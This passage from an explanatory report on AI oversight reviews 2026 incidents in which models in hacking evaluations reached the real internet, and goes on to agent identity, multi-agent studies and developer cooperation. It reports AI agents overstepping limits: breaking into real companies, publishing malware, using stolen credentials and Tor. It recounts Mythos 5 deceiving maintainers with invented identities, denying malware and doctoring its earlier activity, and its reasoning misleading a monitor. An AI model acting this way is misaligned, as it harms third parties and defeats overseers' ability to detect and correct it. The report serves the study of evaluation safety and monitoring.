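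The plan covers other companies in much less detail. It calls for clear authority over when to notify affected parties "where appropriate", but does not set a deadline or specify what OpenAI would share. ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for 'radical transparency' in wake of OpenAI attack* reports that Clément Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, wanted OpenAI to release the details of the attack for others to study and provide $100 million worth of computing resources for cyber defence. OpenAI has since published a detailed report, six weeks after the intrusion. It can help other companies prepare for a similar attack, but a report published that late cannot help the next victim identify whose agents are on its servers.

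## Incidents found only after another laboratory's disclosure

On 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI announced that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, Anthropic began searching the records of its own cybersecurity tests for anything similar. It found worrying transcripts the same day and stopped all such tests. By the next day it had identified three incidents in which Claude had broken into the systems of real organisations, the earliest in April.

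Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a search of 141,006 evaluation runs, six of which were involved in the incidents. Anthropic tried to notify the three organisations on 27 July. The two it reached had not noticed the intrusions.

### An internet connection nobody had checked

The runs were capture-the-flag exercises built by Irregular, an outside company that tests AI models. In these exercises, a model has to break into a fictional company's computers and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Claude's instructions described a simulation without internet access and set no limits on where to look. The machines were online because of what Anthropic calls a misunderstanding with Irregular, and neither company knew until the July review. Claude could use this open connection, whereas OpenAI's agents had needed a previously unknown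 software flaw to get out. Claude then got into real systems by basic methods, such as exploiting weak passwords.

In August, Anthropic discovered that its search had missed some runs that also had internet access. One of them, from January 2026, contained a fourth incident, bringing the total to seven runs. For Opus 4.7, the table describes the most aggressive of four similar runs.

| Model | Runs | What it did | Why it ended |
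|---|---|---|---|
| Early version of Opus 4.6 | 1 | Took over a stranger's machine with a password it found there | Used up its text allowance |
| Opus 4.7 | 4 | Attacked a real company with almost the same name as the fictional one, copied user records and deleted an account | The company's system stopped responding |
| Mythos 5 | 1 | Published a malicious package on PyPI, a public library of Python software, and used credentials stolen from a security company | The session timed out |
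| Internal research model | 1 | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application | The model concluded that the target was real and stopped |

Nobody at Anthropic or Irregular stopped any of these runs, though each involved roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work. Mythos 5 reached the internet at about its 30th action and published the package at about its 1,400th, so an alert at that first point would probably have given staff hours to respond. In the January run, Claude accidentally made its target unreachable and tried to abandon the task, but a fault in the harness prevented it. It tried to give up seven more times later in the run.

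### What a random sample would have found

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that before July, the company watched some high-risk evaluations in real time but generally ran automated reviews on only a sample of transcripts afterwards. Sampling works badly for events this rare. If a reviewer draws a share *s* of the runs at random, each bad run has a 1 − *s* chance of being left out, so the chance of including at least one of the six is 1 − (1 − *s*)⁶. To cover all three July incidents, the sample must include the only run from each of two incidents and at least one of the four Opus 4.7 runs from the third.

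| Share sampled | Runs read | Chance of including any bad run | Chance of covering all three incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1,400 | 6% | Under 0.001% |
| 11% | 15,400 | 50% | 0.4% |
| 32% | 45,000 | 90% | 8% |
| 71% | 100,000 | Over 99.9% | 50% |

The Mythos 5 transcript has 1,881 actions, which would take a person more than five hours to read at ten seconds each. Even if the average run were a tenth as long, ten people reading six hours a day would need about 27 working weeks to get through 15,400 runs.

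They might also have read a bad run without recognising it. The task was to attack a company, and a log of an attack on a real company looks much like a log of an attack on an invented one. Anthropic later ran one of its general offline monitors on the transcripts. It flagged only about 1 per cent of Mythos 5's actions, because the model's written reasoning led the monitor to treat everything as simulated. When researchers removed the reasoning, the monitor flagged about half. This supports the design of Claude Code's automated check, which is not given the agent's own prose. The offline monitor would have caught the attacks by Opus 4.7 and the research model, though it would probably have caught the second only because the research model eventually wrote about the harm it had done. Wider use of general monitors could therefore have exposed two of the three incidents, but even a monitor that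 read every line could have missed the Mythos 5 incident, which worried Anthropic most.

After OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic could ask the narrower question of whether any supposedly sealed test had reached the internet. Software can do much of this check by searching for public web addresses. When Anthropic widened its search to about 481 million transcripts, this software check left 9.2 million, or less than 2 per cent, for Claude to examine. AI reviewers could handle that volume once someone had told them what to look for. The search found the same four incidents and nothing else as severe.

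A narrow search can also miss incidents. The July search covered only runs in which Anthropic believed that Claude could have reached the internet, so it left out the January run, where Anthropic wrongly believed that Claude could not. Anthropic came across the missing transcripts while gathering material for METR's independent review.

### One testing company and four developers

Irregular also tested models for Anthropic's competitors. Willison (2026) quotes OpenAI's statement that a mistake in Irregular's environment had let an OpenAI model attack a real website whose address matched the name of a fictional target. Meta confirmed in early August that its Muse Spark model had exploited a weakness in another company's service after Irregular mistakenly gave the model internet access. Meta promised a full account once it had the facts, according to *Meta becomes third major AI lab after Anthropic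 and OpenAI to admit* (Osmonbekov, 2026).

Google's Gemini broke into three companies in May during a test by Irregular. Google knew by July but said nothing publicly until *The Wall Street Journal* asked in September. Google argued that the intrusions did not warrant disclosure because the model had caused no harm and had stopped each time it identified the company as real.

*Addressing Recent Incidents* traces all the disclosures by Irregular's customers to one underlying issue in a single evaluation scenario. Anthropic describes several different fictional scenarios, so the two accounts do not quite match, but both point to a common fault. The four developers' reports of break-ins are therefore weaker evidence than four independent failures would be. A common fault also means that an early discovery by one developer could have protected the others. If Anthropic had noticed its January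 run at the time, Irregular could have looked for the open connection months before Gemini's break-ins in May.

The case of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese developer Moonshot, is much less certain. Asharq Al-Awsat's *Chinese Startup Moonshot’s AI Model Breaks Out of Testing Environment, Researchers Say* reports that a US research firm, Frontier Security, claimed the model had bypassed a test environment, and that Moonshot did not immediately respond to Reuters. Insurance Journal (2026) quotes a rebuttal that the claim came without evidence and that the problem was how the tool had been configured. Neither article reports that Kimi K3 broke into another organisation, so the case adds little to the evidence from the other developers.

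### The UK institute's open connection

The UK AI Security Institute detected its incident through its own security monitoring, three days after the misbehaviour began. On the morning of 28 July, the monitoring flagged data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that disguises where internet traffic comes from. Staff found that an agent had proposed malicious code to a real open-source project on GitHub. Within an hour of the alert, they had ended every run and isolated the machines.

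AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs in which seven models attempted a security challenge on two simulated networks. In ten runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions on the live internet. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in one of its 35 runs. Misbehaviour this common is easy to find by sampling. Someone reading eight runs chosen at random would have had an even chance of seeing some, whereas the same chance at Anthropic would have required reading 15,400 runs.

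In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to get its malicious code into the project by deceiving the people who ran it. It researched them, emailed them under invented names, and used a second account to pose as an independent reviewer who had found nothing wrong. When someone warned publicly that the code contained malware, the agent denied it and edited its earlier activity to look harmless. A human maintainer, who was not part of the test and had no reason to know that a government institute was running it, refused to approve the code. UK AISI found no evidence of real-world harm. Its own alert came only because the agent had used Tor to get around restrictions on GitHub, and might have come later if the agent had not needed Tor.

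Unlike Irregular, UK AISI had left the internet connection open on purpose, to measure the models' full capabilities. It had also switched off the developers' filters against cyberattacks. In some runs a faulty prompt led the agent to conclude that no permitted solution existed, but agents also went beyond what was permitted in runs where they had everything they needed. UK AISI had no monitor built to watch the test as it ran. It had accepted the risk of open access with earlier models and says it did not reconsider that decision quickly enough as models improved.

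The misbehaviour began four days after OpenAI's announcement and one day after Anthropic had identified its own Mythos 5 incident. UK AISI had not closed its connection in response to news about a different company's models. A specific warning that Mythos 5 had published malware on a public site might have led it to do so. Anthropic's report of 30 July mentions notices to Irregular, the affected organisations and PyPI's operators, but none to other organisations testing the model.

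### Bad set-up or outgrown monitoring?

In July, Anthropic called its incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment. Alignment is how well a model's behaviour matches what people intend. A good deal supports Anthropic's view. Anyone who tried to load a public website from inside the test machines could have found the open connection in seconds, and Anthropic admits that it relied largely on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the environment. Stokel-Walker's *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests* quotes Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute as saying, "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks." In her view, talk of AI "going rogue" can hide the human decisions that made the incidents possible.

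By September, Anthropic had withdrawn its claim because it decided it had relied too heavily on what the models wrote about their own beliefs. Its researchers showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 each piece of evidence from the incident in isolation, and the copies judged 79 per cent of it to come from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly identified evidence as real at only about 1 per cent of its actions. The researchers also replayed parts of the run with stronger signs that the internet was real. Mythos 5 acknowledged possible harm more often but kept going about as often as before. It gave up its original route for publishing the package only when a message explicitly stated that the host was on the public internet.

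Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, sees a pattern of agents at several developers choosing useful but unauthorised routes. The shared fault at Irregular explains why so many models got onto the internet at once, but not why they behaved so differently there. Gemini stopped when it found that its targets were real, while Opus 4.7 recognised a real company and carried on.

The set-up therefore explains how the models got out, and their training helps explain what they did next, but neither accounts for the months of delay. The evidence suggests that the incidents went unnoticed because Anthropic had not looked for them. Once it did, it found three in about a day, using AI tools it already had. Katie Moussouris, founder of the security firm Luta Security, told Osmonbekov that she was surprised by how long detection took and by the lack of real-time monitoring.

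Growing capability still contributed, because it made existing arrangements more dangerous even though nobody had changed them. An open connection does little harm when a model cannot do much with it, but Mythos 5 could open an email account, publish working malware and use the credentials it stole. Its reasoning could also mislead a monitor.

UK AISI is now adding tighter network controls and live monitoring to such tests. Anthropic now asks outside testers to verify that an environment is sealed, confirm that each task has a solution, and use a monitor that can end a run. Prompts must also give instructions such as "You should not access the internet", because the old wording made a claim about the environment that proved false. Instructions alone are a weak barrier. When researchers inserted a reminder of the permitted targets immediately before Mythos 5's next action, the model stopped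 90 per cent of the time, but only 40 per cent when three turns separated the reminder from the action.

### Criticism from Congress

Twenty-two members of the US Congress wrote to Anthropic on 10 August (Rep. Casar's office, 2026). They asked why Irregular had not detected the incidents and whether Anthropic had learned of them only because of OpenAI's disclosure. They also questioned whether the models' written reasoning was enough to support the label "operational failure". Anthropic dropped that label a month later for much the same reason.

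Anthropic replied on 24 August, and Representative Greg Casar (2026) called the reply insufficient in a second letter. He noted that the earliest incident then known had gone undetected for roughly three months, and that nothing suggested Anthropic's own systems "would ever have caught these incidents". Anthropic had answered that the safeguards on its released models would have prevented the behaviour. Casar objected that nobody outside the company could check this without the logs.

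In September, Anthropic published the Mythos 5 transcript and the results of tests on its safeguards. Its cyberattack filters would have blocked the three incidents reported in July, but they would also have stopped the evaluations almost at once, because they react to the instructions for a hacking exercise. Anthropic therefore does not use them in such evaluations. These results are reassuring for ordinary customers, but they do not explain why nobody was monitoring the evaluations.

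Counting from the January incident, the delay was about seven months, longer than Casar knew. He had also asked whether anyone at Anthropic or Irregular saw unusual network traffic before 23 July, and whose job it was to read the network logs. If the logs recorded the traffic but nobody was assigned to read them, the first break-in could have been caught without a better AI monitor.

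## Agents that interact across organisations

In the incidents of 2026, agents got into other organisations' systems by accident. Companies have also begun deliberately letting agents deal with outsiders, for example in purchasing and customer service. Reid and colleagues describe how a company's control weakens at each boundary. They draw on published research and conversations with industry, so their account is better evidence of how such systems could fail than of how often they do. As of mid-2026, they had not yet seen a company deliberately connect agents even across its own departments. Walmart uses agents to negotiate with some of its suppliers, but people still negotiate for the suppliers.

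To illustrate the shift in control, suppose a company buys computer servers through an agent. The agent deals first with the company's own systems, then with suppliers' agents on a marketplace, and finally with unknown agents on the open internet.

### Inside one company

Suppose a single organisation governs all the agents, and an employee asks its general assistant for "two servers like the last ones, for the Perth office". The assistant passes this sentence to the purchasing agent. The request doesn't specify which earlier order the employee means, so the purchasing agent guesses and buys the wrong model. Reid and colleagues describe the same failure with a flight booking, and cite a study in which poor coordination between agents accounted for roughly a third of failures in multi-agent systems.

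The main remedy is a form with fixed fields, such as model, quantity and delivery address. If a field is empty, the purchasing agent has to ask before it buys anything. The company can impose this rule by itself because it runs both agents. It can also read every log, check the final order against the original request, and shut down any agent.

An organisation's staff may still fall behind its agents. Reid and colleagues use the term "oversight saturation" for the point at which agents produce more activity than reviewers can attend to. Approval fatigue is part of this, but a system of agents is also harder to review because each agent holds only part of the explanation for a decision. A reviewer who wants to know why an order went wrong may have to piece together several logs. If every agent can message every other, ten agents have 45 possible channels between them and twenty have 190. Saturation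 can also go unnoticed, because reviewers keep approving orders and nothing looks wrong until a bad one gets through.

Reid and colleagues suggest setting a maximum load for each reviewer and building that limit into the system. When the queue grows too long, the system slows down, pauses its less important agents or calls in more reviewers. Automated rules handle actions that are low-risk and easy to reverse. The company can do all of this without outside help, although its agents lose some speed.

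### Teams in which nobody owns the result

A team of agents may behave worse than a single agent would, even with enough reviewers and clear forms. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams built from the same model. In one task, agents wrote a program to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treatment cost $4,000, discharge cost $500, and a missed case was fatal. The program was supposed to catch at least 95 per cent of cases at an average cost of no more than $1,000 per patient.

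No program could meet both goals, and the researchers wanted to see which one the agents would give up. The test set had 100 patients, 28 of them with sepsis, and even perfect targeting would have cost $1,445 per patient.

Each team had eight coders and a manager that split the work into eight parts. The researchers ran each arrangement about 30 times per model. With Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, the teams' programs had a sepsis detection rate 59 percentage points lower than the single agents' programs. The gap was about 35 points for Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, but 5 for Opus 4.1 and 1 for Sonnet 4.6. On a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, and the other models had gaps of 12 to 17. A company therefore cannot use a model's general ability, or tests of one agent, to predict how a team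 will behave.

Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the gap to diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to the others. Agents in teams tested the finished program on real data less often, so they noticed fewer harmful results. They also tried less often to fix the ones they noticed. When the researchers controlled for these behaviours, the single agent's average advantage on the sepsis task fell from 24 points to 4. The link was weaker on the news task.

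The remedies provide better evidence, because the researchers controlled them directly. Having agents review each other's work did not reliably close the gap, even when the reviewers were told to look for safety problems. Neither did telling all eight coders that each was personally responsible for safety. The most dependable remedy was for the manager to write a safety specification and put one coder in charge of safety, with the power to change any file. On the sepsis task, this raised the share of cases caught by an average of 32 percentage points over the ordinary team.

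The study covered only Claude models and deliberately gave them conflicting goals, so the gaps may be smaller in everyday work. Still, the contrast between eight responsible agents and one suggests that under any scheme of shared oversight, companies that all agree to watch for a problem may each assume that another is dealing with it. A company can appoint a safety lead for its own agents, but appointing one across several companies requires an agreement between them.

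### On a shared marketplace

A marketplace with common rules is a case of federated governance. In an example from Reid and colleagues, a buyer authorises its purchasing agent to spend up to $20,000 on servers. The agent negotiates with a seller's agent for several days. Partway through, the buyer realises that the limit should have been $10,000 and lowers it. The purchasing agent checked its authority only at the start, so it closes a deal above the new limit.

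The buyer is responsible for this mistake and could have prevented it by making the agent check its limit again before committing, or by having a person approve large purchases. But once the deal is done, the buyer cannot reverse it alone, and the seller may already have shipped the servers. The marketplace can provide a cooling-off period, require both agents to confirm the terms before a sale, and settle disputes.

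Price collusion makes a stronger case for shared control, because the companies involved profit from it. Pricing agents may each learn that undercutting a rival only starts a price war, and settle on high prices without exchanging a message. Reid and colleagues cite a study of German petrol stations, which found that margins rose by roughly 36 per cent in markets with two or three competitors after the stations adopted pricing algorithms. Those algorithms were not language models, but they show that software can raise prices without any visible agreement. The collusion would not be apparent from one seller's log, but the marketplace can compare price movements across sellers and suspend the agents involved. A marketplace that earns a commission on each sale may be reluctant to investigate, however.

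### One agent each, or one agent for all

Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026), in *Worse Together*, tested what happens when agents for different people draw on the same resource. They built 77 scenarios in four simulated settings and usually ran each arrangement 20 times per scenario, with up to five models. In one arrangement, a single coordinator agent served everyone. In another, each person had their own agent and the agents could message each other. The table gives results for Claude Opus 5 in three of the settings.

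| Shared resource | Measure of success | One agent for all | One agent each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget for 4 to 16 researchers | Value of finished jobs, as a share of the best possible | 64% | 30% |
| Queue for merging code before a deadline | Value of merged changes, as a share of the best possible | 92% | 81% |
| Full calendar at a clinic | Urgent patients booked in time and displaced patients rebooked | 84% | 71% |

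In the fourth setting, personal assistants arranged group meals and trips. Across the models tested, the coordinator honoured one user's particular request about twice as often as the separate agents did.

With the computing budget, many of the separate agents never acted, especially in large groups. The share of Sonnet 5 agents that did anything fell from 66 per cent in groups of four to 10 per cent in groups of sixteen. GPT and Qwen agents instead stopped or shrank other users' jobs without consent about four to seven times per run. Runs with such interference usually scored higher than runs without it, so a group can score well even when some of its members are treated badly.

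The personal assistants often placed the order before reading their messages. The request was sent to the ordering agent in at least 94 per cent of completed runs, but the agent had read it before ordering in only 47 to 67 per cent. Paliskara and colleagues then reran failed cases with a check that blocked the order until the agent had opened its messages. With Opus 5, the agents honoured the request in 73 per cent of these reruns, compared with 46 per cent of reruns without any change. When only one lead agent could place the order, the figure was 47 per cent, hardly better than in the unchanged reruns.

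Only the platform's owner could install that check. Better instructions were a simpler fix for the clinic, and raised the Opus 5 agents' success rate from 71 to 95 per cent, well above the coordinator's. But all the agents received those instructions, and a patient can't control how other patients' agents work.

A single agent acting for everyone is a useful baseline, but competitors would rarely accept one. A buyer, for example, would be unlikely to use an agent that also negotiates for the seller. The scores in the table also measure results for the whole group, and some users may do better with an agent that represents only them.

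### On the open internet

Suppose the purchasing agent now finds a cheap supplier through a public directory. No common authority vouches for the supplier, so the agent consults a reputation service, finds hundreds of good reviews, and pays. The servers never arrive. One operator wrote all the reviews under different identities, which computer scientists call a Sybil attack.

Creating many identities can be very easy. On Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, security researchers linked more than 1.5 million agents to about 17,000 people, an average of nearly 90 each. Many of those agents may have been harmless, but a reputation service that counted each one as independent would greatly overestimate how many people they represented.

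The buyer can treat every unknown agent as potentially hostile, restrict what its own agent may do, and cap that agent's spending. These measures limit the buyer's losses, but the buyer still would not know who wrote the reviews. To find out, it needs an identity system that links agents to verified people or companies, and Reid and colleagues find no widely trusted system of this kind for the open internet.

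| Setting | What goes wrong | What the buyer can do alone | What others must provide |
|---|---|---|---|
| One company | Agent guesses missing details | Require a complete form, check the order, stop the agent | Nothing |
| Shared marketplace | Agent exceeds its new limit | Recheck the limit, approve large purchases | Cooling-off period, dispute process |
| Open internet | Fake reviews win the agent's trust | Cap spending, treat strangers as hostile | Verified identities, reliable reputation service |

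An organisation may enter a harder setting without meaning to, as Reid and colleagues' own warnings suggest, although they describe entering one as a choice. For example, a company may build a customer-service agent for people and assume that it controls the whole system, until a customer sends an agent instead. Telling agents from people is getting harder because capable agents increasingly defeat the tests that websites use to keep software out.

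### Identifying agents and those responsible for them

On the open internet, the buyer lacks information about the other side. *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) proposes that agents carry identifiers, for example in the header of a web request. An identifier could lead to an "agent card" that lists the underlying model, the agent's permissions and the people or companies behind it. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, 2024) proposes an identifier for each running instance, such as a single chat session. Two copies of one model can have different tools and instructions, so a seller would not learn much from the model's name alone.

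An identifier also needs a link to someone who can answer for the agent. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) calls this "identity binding". A trusted service would verify the identity of a person or company and link it to the agent or its actions. The identity need not be public, just as a car's number plate lets the authorities trace the owner while other drivers see only the plate.

*Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) points out that current protocols can show that an agent exists and has technical permission to act, but not who is legally responsible for it or whether that person validly authorised it to act. The paper proposes a register that ties each agent to a legal person. In the marketplace example, the seller could use such a register to find out whose agent it was dealing with, but it would also need an up-to-date record of the spending limit to know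 that the agent had exceeded it.

### Shared logs and recall

After a failed purchase, the buyer's log shows what its agent sent and the seller's log shows what arrived. Reid and colleagues suggest that each company sign its own log and that all use a common identity system, so that investigators can join the records. A signature makes later tampering detectable and commits the company to its account, but it does not prove that the account is true.

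Common identifiers might have shortened the investigation in July 2026, when OpenAI and Hugging Face connected their cases through stolen credentials. The identifiers would have helped only if the agents had carried them outside the test environment. An agent that gets out through an unauthorised route may well leave its identifier behind, so a service would have to treat a missing identifier as a warning.

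Identifiers would also make it easier to recall an agent. Inside one company, an agent that supervises others can pass on a shutdown order to every agent it has started, and time limits can stop any that the order doesn't reach. When an agent works across companies, someone must also cancel its credentials and tell everyone who accepts them. Reid and colleagues find no reliable way to do this without a central provider. Credentials that expire quickly reduce the problem, but they work poorly for agents that run for months.

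Stopping a failure that spreads across several platforms is even harder, because no standards body has brought the operators together to plan for it. An operator that stopped other companies' business might also face legal claims. Even a quick recall would not undo purchases the agent had already completed.

### Where the standards stand

Several countries are developing standards for AI agents. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that the United States launched an AI Agent Standards Initiative this year and that Singapore's framework treats identity as a core safeguard. China's internet regulator has called for a central platform that would record each agent's developer, declared capabilities and compliance certificates, and a Chinese standards committee is drafting rules for agent identity codes. If these systems develop separately, an agent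 with a valid identity in one country may not be recognised in another.

Standards for logging are closer to completion. According to *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026), an international standard for AI system logs was in final draft by late August, and a European one was still awaiting approval in late September. Agreeing on what a system should record is useful, but companies would still have to decide when to share those records with each other.

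Identifying agents has progressed faster in payments. Mastercard's Agent Pay, which launched in Australia in January 2026, lets merchants and banks see that an agent made a purchase on a cardholder's behalf. Card companies had a head start because merchants and banks already follow their rules. Reid and colleagues note that the technical standards for digital identities on the open internet are also mature, but that no organisation has taken on issuing these identities to agents at scale.

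### Privacy, cost and agents that stay outside

An agent that books someone's travel, answers their email and pays their bills leaves a log that is effectively a record of their life. Chan and colleagues warn that governments or deployers could use such logs for surveillance. They suggest keeping only what the risk justifies, publishing statistics instead of individual records, and releasing a named person's log only for a compelling reason. A deployer can also monitor an agent live without storing what it does. Each of these limits makes investigation harder, because some harms take months to appear and the logs needed to trace them may not have been kept.

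Detailed logs also cost money to store and need skilled people to interpret them. Testing agents together, which Reid and colleagues recommend for shared marketplaces, can be expensive too. Paliskara and colleagues report that one pass through 74 scenarios with a group of Opus 5 agents processed about 3.4 billion tokens (the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes), or about 46 million per scenario. A large marketplace could afford this testing more easily than a small supplier.

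The hardest problem to solve is that people can download a model and run an agent on their own computer, where no deployer issues an identifier or keeps a log. Chan and colleagues suggest that cloud companies could watch for very large deployments, but this would miss a handful of agents on a home computer. Websites could refuse agents without identifiers, which would give honest operators a reason to use them, but a dishonest operator could have the agent pose as a person. Websites could then demand proof of identity from every human visitor, which would considerably reduce privacy.

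Identifiers can be useful even if many agents never carry one. Chan thinks they are most justified where an agent could have a large effect, such as in financial transactions. A marketplace could let anonymous agents browse and ask for quotes but require a verified owner before a large sale. On the open internet, the company buying servers could limit orders from unverified suppliers to an amount it can afford to lose.

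## What competing developers can do together: sharing warnings and pacing development

Nobody can see all activity across AI services the way a marketplace's owner can see every sale on it. A person who wants to misuse AI can therefore open accounts with several developers and split the work among them.

Suppose someone sends 400 suspicious requests in a day, split evenly among five developers, and each developer raises an alarm at 100. Each sees only 80, so none raises an alarm. If they combined their counts, they would see 400, four times the threshold.

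Such requests arrive among harmless ones that look similar, so pooled data includes both. Suppose each of five developers gets about 2,500 lookalike requests a day from honest users, with a standard deviation of 50. An extra 80 requests at one developer is then a rise of 1.6 standard deviations, and chance alone produces a rise at least that large about one day in 18. In the pooled total of 12,500, random variations partly cancel out, so the standard deviation is only about 112. The extra 400 requests are a rise of 3.6 standard deviations, which chance produces about one day in 6,000. If misuse is spread evenly over *k* developers of similar size, pooling makes the rise √*k* times as large in standard deviations.

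More reviewers would not help any of the five, because each lacks the others' records. The pooled count shows only that something is happening. To stop it, the developers have to work out which accounts belong together, which requires sharing customer information.

### Espionage and copying

In September 2025, Anthropic noticed suspicious use of Claude Code, a released product, and spent about ten days tracing it. Its report, *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), attributes the activity to a Chinese state-sponsored group that had targeted roughly thirty organisations and broken into a few of them. Anthropic estimated that AI did 80 to 90 per cent of the work. Many requests looked routine in isolation, and investigators could see their purpose only by putting them together.

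Anthropic banned the group's accounts, warned victims and contacted the authorities. It could do this because it held the records of everything the group had done through Claude. If the group had divided its work evenly among five developers, each would have started its investigation with about a fifth of the evidence.

Another kind of misuse, distillation, has affected several developers at once. It involves training a cheaper model on the answers of a better one. Just Security reports that in February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of using more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate over 16 million exchanges with Claude. That averages about 670 exchanges per account, which need not look unusual for a busy customer, so the scale is visible only when someone groups the accounts. OpenAI told a congressional committee that DeepSeek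 employees had found ways around its access restrictions, and Google documented similar attempts against its Gemini models.

Two months later, Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reported that the three rivals had begun sharing information to detect such copying. Its sources were people familiar with the matter, and it does not establish how many copying attempts the sharing has stopped.

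### What the Frontier Model Forum shares

The rivals exchanged this information through the Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit they founded with Microsoft in 2023. Meserole (2026), its executive director, told a congressional subcommittee in June that the forum's six members were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.

In March 2025, the members of the Frontier Model Forum signed an agreement to share information about risks specific to the most advanced AI. The Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* and *Progress Update* describe three categories of information.

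| Category | Examples |
|---|---|
| Vulnerabilities | Ways around a model's safeguards, tampering with training data |
| Threats | Who may be trying to break into or manipulate a model, and technical signs of an attack |
| Capabilities of concern | Abilities related to cyberattacks, to model autonomy, or to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons |

Sharing is voluntary. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* explains that members' experts and lawyers spent a year defining what the agreement would cover. The full text is not public, so outsiders cannot tell how soon a member should pass on a warning or whether it faces any consequences for withholding one. The Forum says members have exchanged security vulnerabilities, collections of "jailbreaks" (prompts that get around a model's safeguards) and improved safety procedures.

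The best-documented use is against copying, where the members' interests align most closely. The Decoder cites an official US estimate that copying costs American developers billions of dollars a year. But a warning about a developer's own mistake embarrasses the sender and mostly helps its rivals. All four developers whose models got out of Irregular's tests belong to the Forum, yet Anthropic began its search only after OpenAI's public announcement. A contractor's faulty test environment also doesn't clearly fit any of the three categories, though what the models did with the open connection arguably falls under autonomy or cyberattacks.

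The Frontier Model Forum accepts that its members need more encouragement to share information. Its May 2026 brief called for clearer frameworks and protections, and suggested learning from cybersecurity, where companies have exchanged information about attackers for longer (Frontier Model Forum, 2026). It also described developers voluntarily briefing governments on a new capability or on early results from their own simulated attacks.

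### Testing each other's models

In June and July 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own alignment tests on the other's released models, with some of the usual safeguards relaxed. They published the results that August in companion reports, both titled *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic–OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise*.

Anthropic found that OpenAI's reasoning model o3 behaved as well as or better than Anthropic's own models overall, but that OpenAI's general-purpose models GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing to help simulated users with harmful requests. OpenAI found that the Claude models declined to answer up to 70 per cent of the questions in one test of factual accuracy, while OpenAI's reasoning models answered more often and made more mistakes. A company that tested only its own models might not have noticed how much it had reduced one of these faults by increasing the other.

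This kind of sharing helps with the difficulty of oversight, since a rival's researchers are among the few people who know what to look for. It came too late to affect the release of these models, because customers were already using them. Earlier access would be more useful but harder to agree on. In August 2025, *Wired* reported that Anthropic had cut off OpenAI's access to Claude but would still allow it for benchmarking and safety tests. Anthropic said OpenAI's staff had broken its terms of service, which barred customers from using Claude to build competing products. A rival could use the same access to test safety or to build a competing product, so the company granting it has to trust the rival to use it only for testing.

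### Why one developer may not want to slow down alone

Sharing warnings and tests lets overseers see more. Pacing development would slow the growth in what AI systems can do, so overseers would have less to catch up with. If the load on reviewers grows 4.6-fold a year, as fast as the world's capacity to run agents, doubling the number of reviewers postpones overload by about five and a half months. If the load grows only 2.1-fold a year, the same doubling postpones it by eleven months.

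Most pacing proposals, however, restrict how capable a model may become or how soon a developer may use it in research, but not how many copies of an existing model people run. They would therefore do more to limit the difficulty of overseeing AI work than the volume of work to oversee.

A developer that slows down alone might lose customers and staff to its rivals. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares this situation to the prisoner's dilemma, a well-known problem in game theory. In the example below, a higher number is better for the developer making the choice.

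| | Rival slows down | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Developer slows down | 3 | 1 |
| Developer races | 4 | 2 |

The developer gains a point by racing, whatever the rival does. The rival faces the same choice, so both race and each gets 2, although each would get 3 if both slowed down.

The outcome can change if the developers face the choice repeatedly and each stops cooperating once the other cheats. A developer that cheats then gains one point immediately and loses one in every later round, so it comes out ahead only if it expects, on average, less than one more round. Cooperation is therefore less likely if developers believe that a decisive lead in AI would end the race. A cheater also gains more if its rival takes several rounds to notice, so an agreement depends on whether the developers can measure one another's progress.

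Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, thinks the incentives are less bleak. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he writes that people often join Anthropic because of a responsible practice. When they tell the companies they turned down why, those companies become more interested in the practice. If this effect is large, a developer that races loses some of its best recruits, and the 4 in the table is too high. His evidence is his own experience of hiring, and it concerns practices that are far less of a sacrifice than giving up a lead.

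### The letter asking for the means to slow down

On 28 July 2026, employees of several developers published a letter titled "Pacing the Frontier". It had 1,134 signatures that day (SiliconANGLE, *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development*, 2026) and more than 1,200 by the next (Nolan, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, 2026). According to SmarterX, the signatories included OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Google DeepMind's co-founder Shane Legg and Amodei.

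They asked the US government to back international work on the technology and rules needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", but did not yet ask anyone to slow down. Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, quotes an OpenAI statement that AI might at some point speed up its own development so much that the world would need to set the pace.

Six weeks later, Amodei argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that developers should start improving their models more slowly so that work on preventing harm could keep up. He proposed giving outside evaluators access similar to an employee's, having democratic governments and industry govern the pace together, and seeking coordination with China while keeping controls on chip exports.

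### How much a waiting period would slow research

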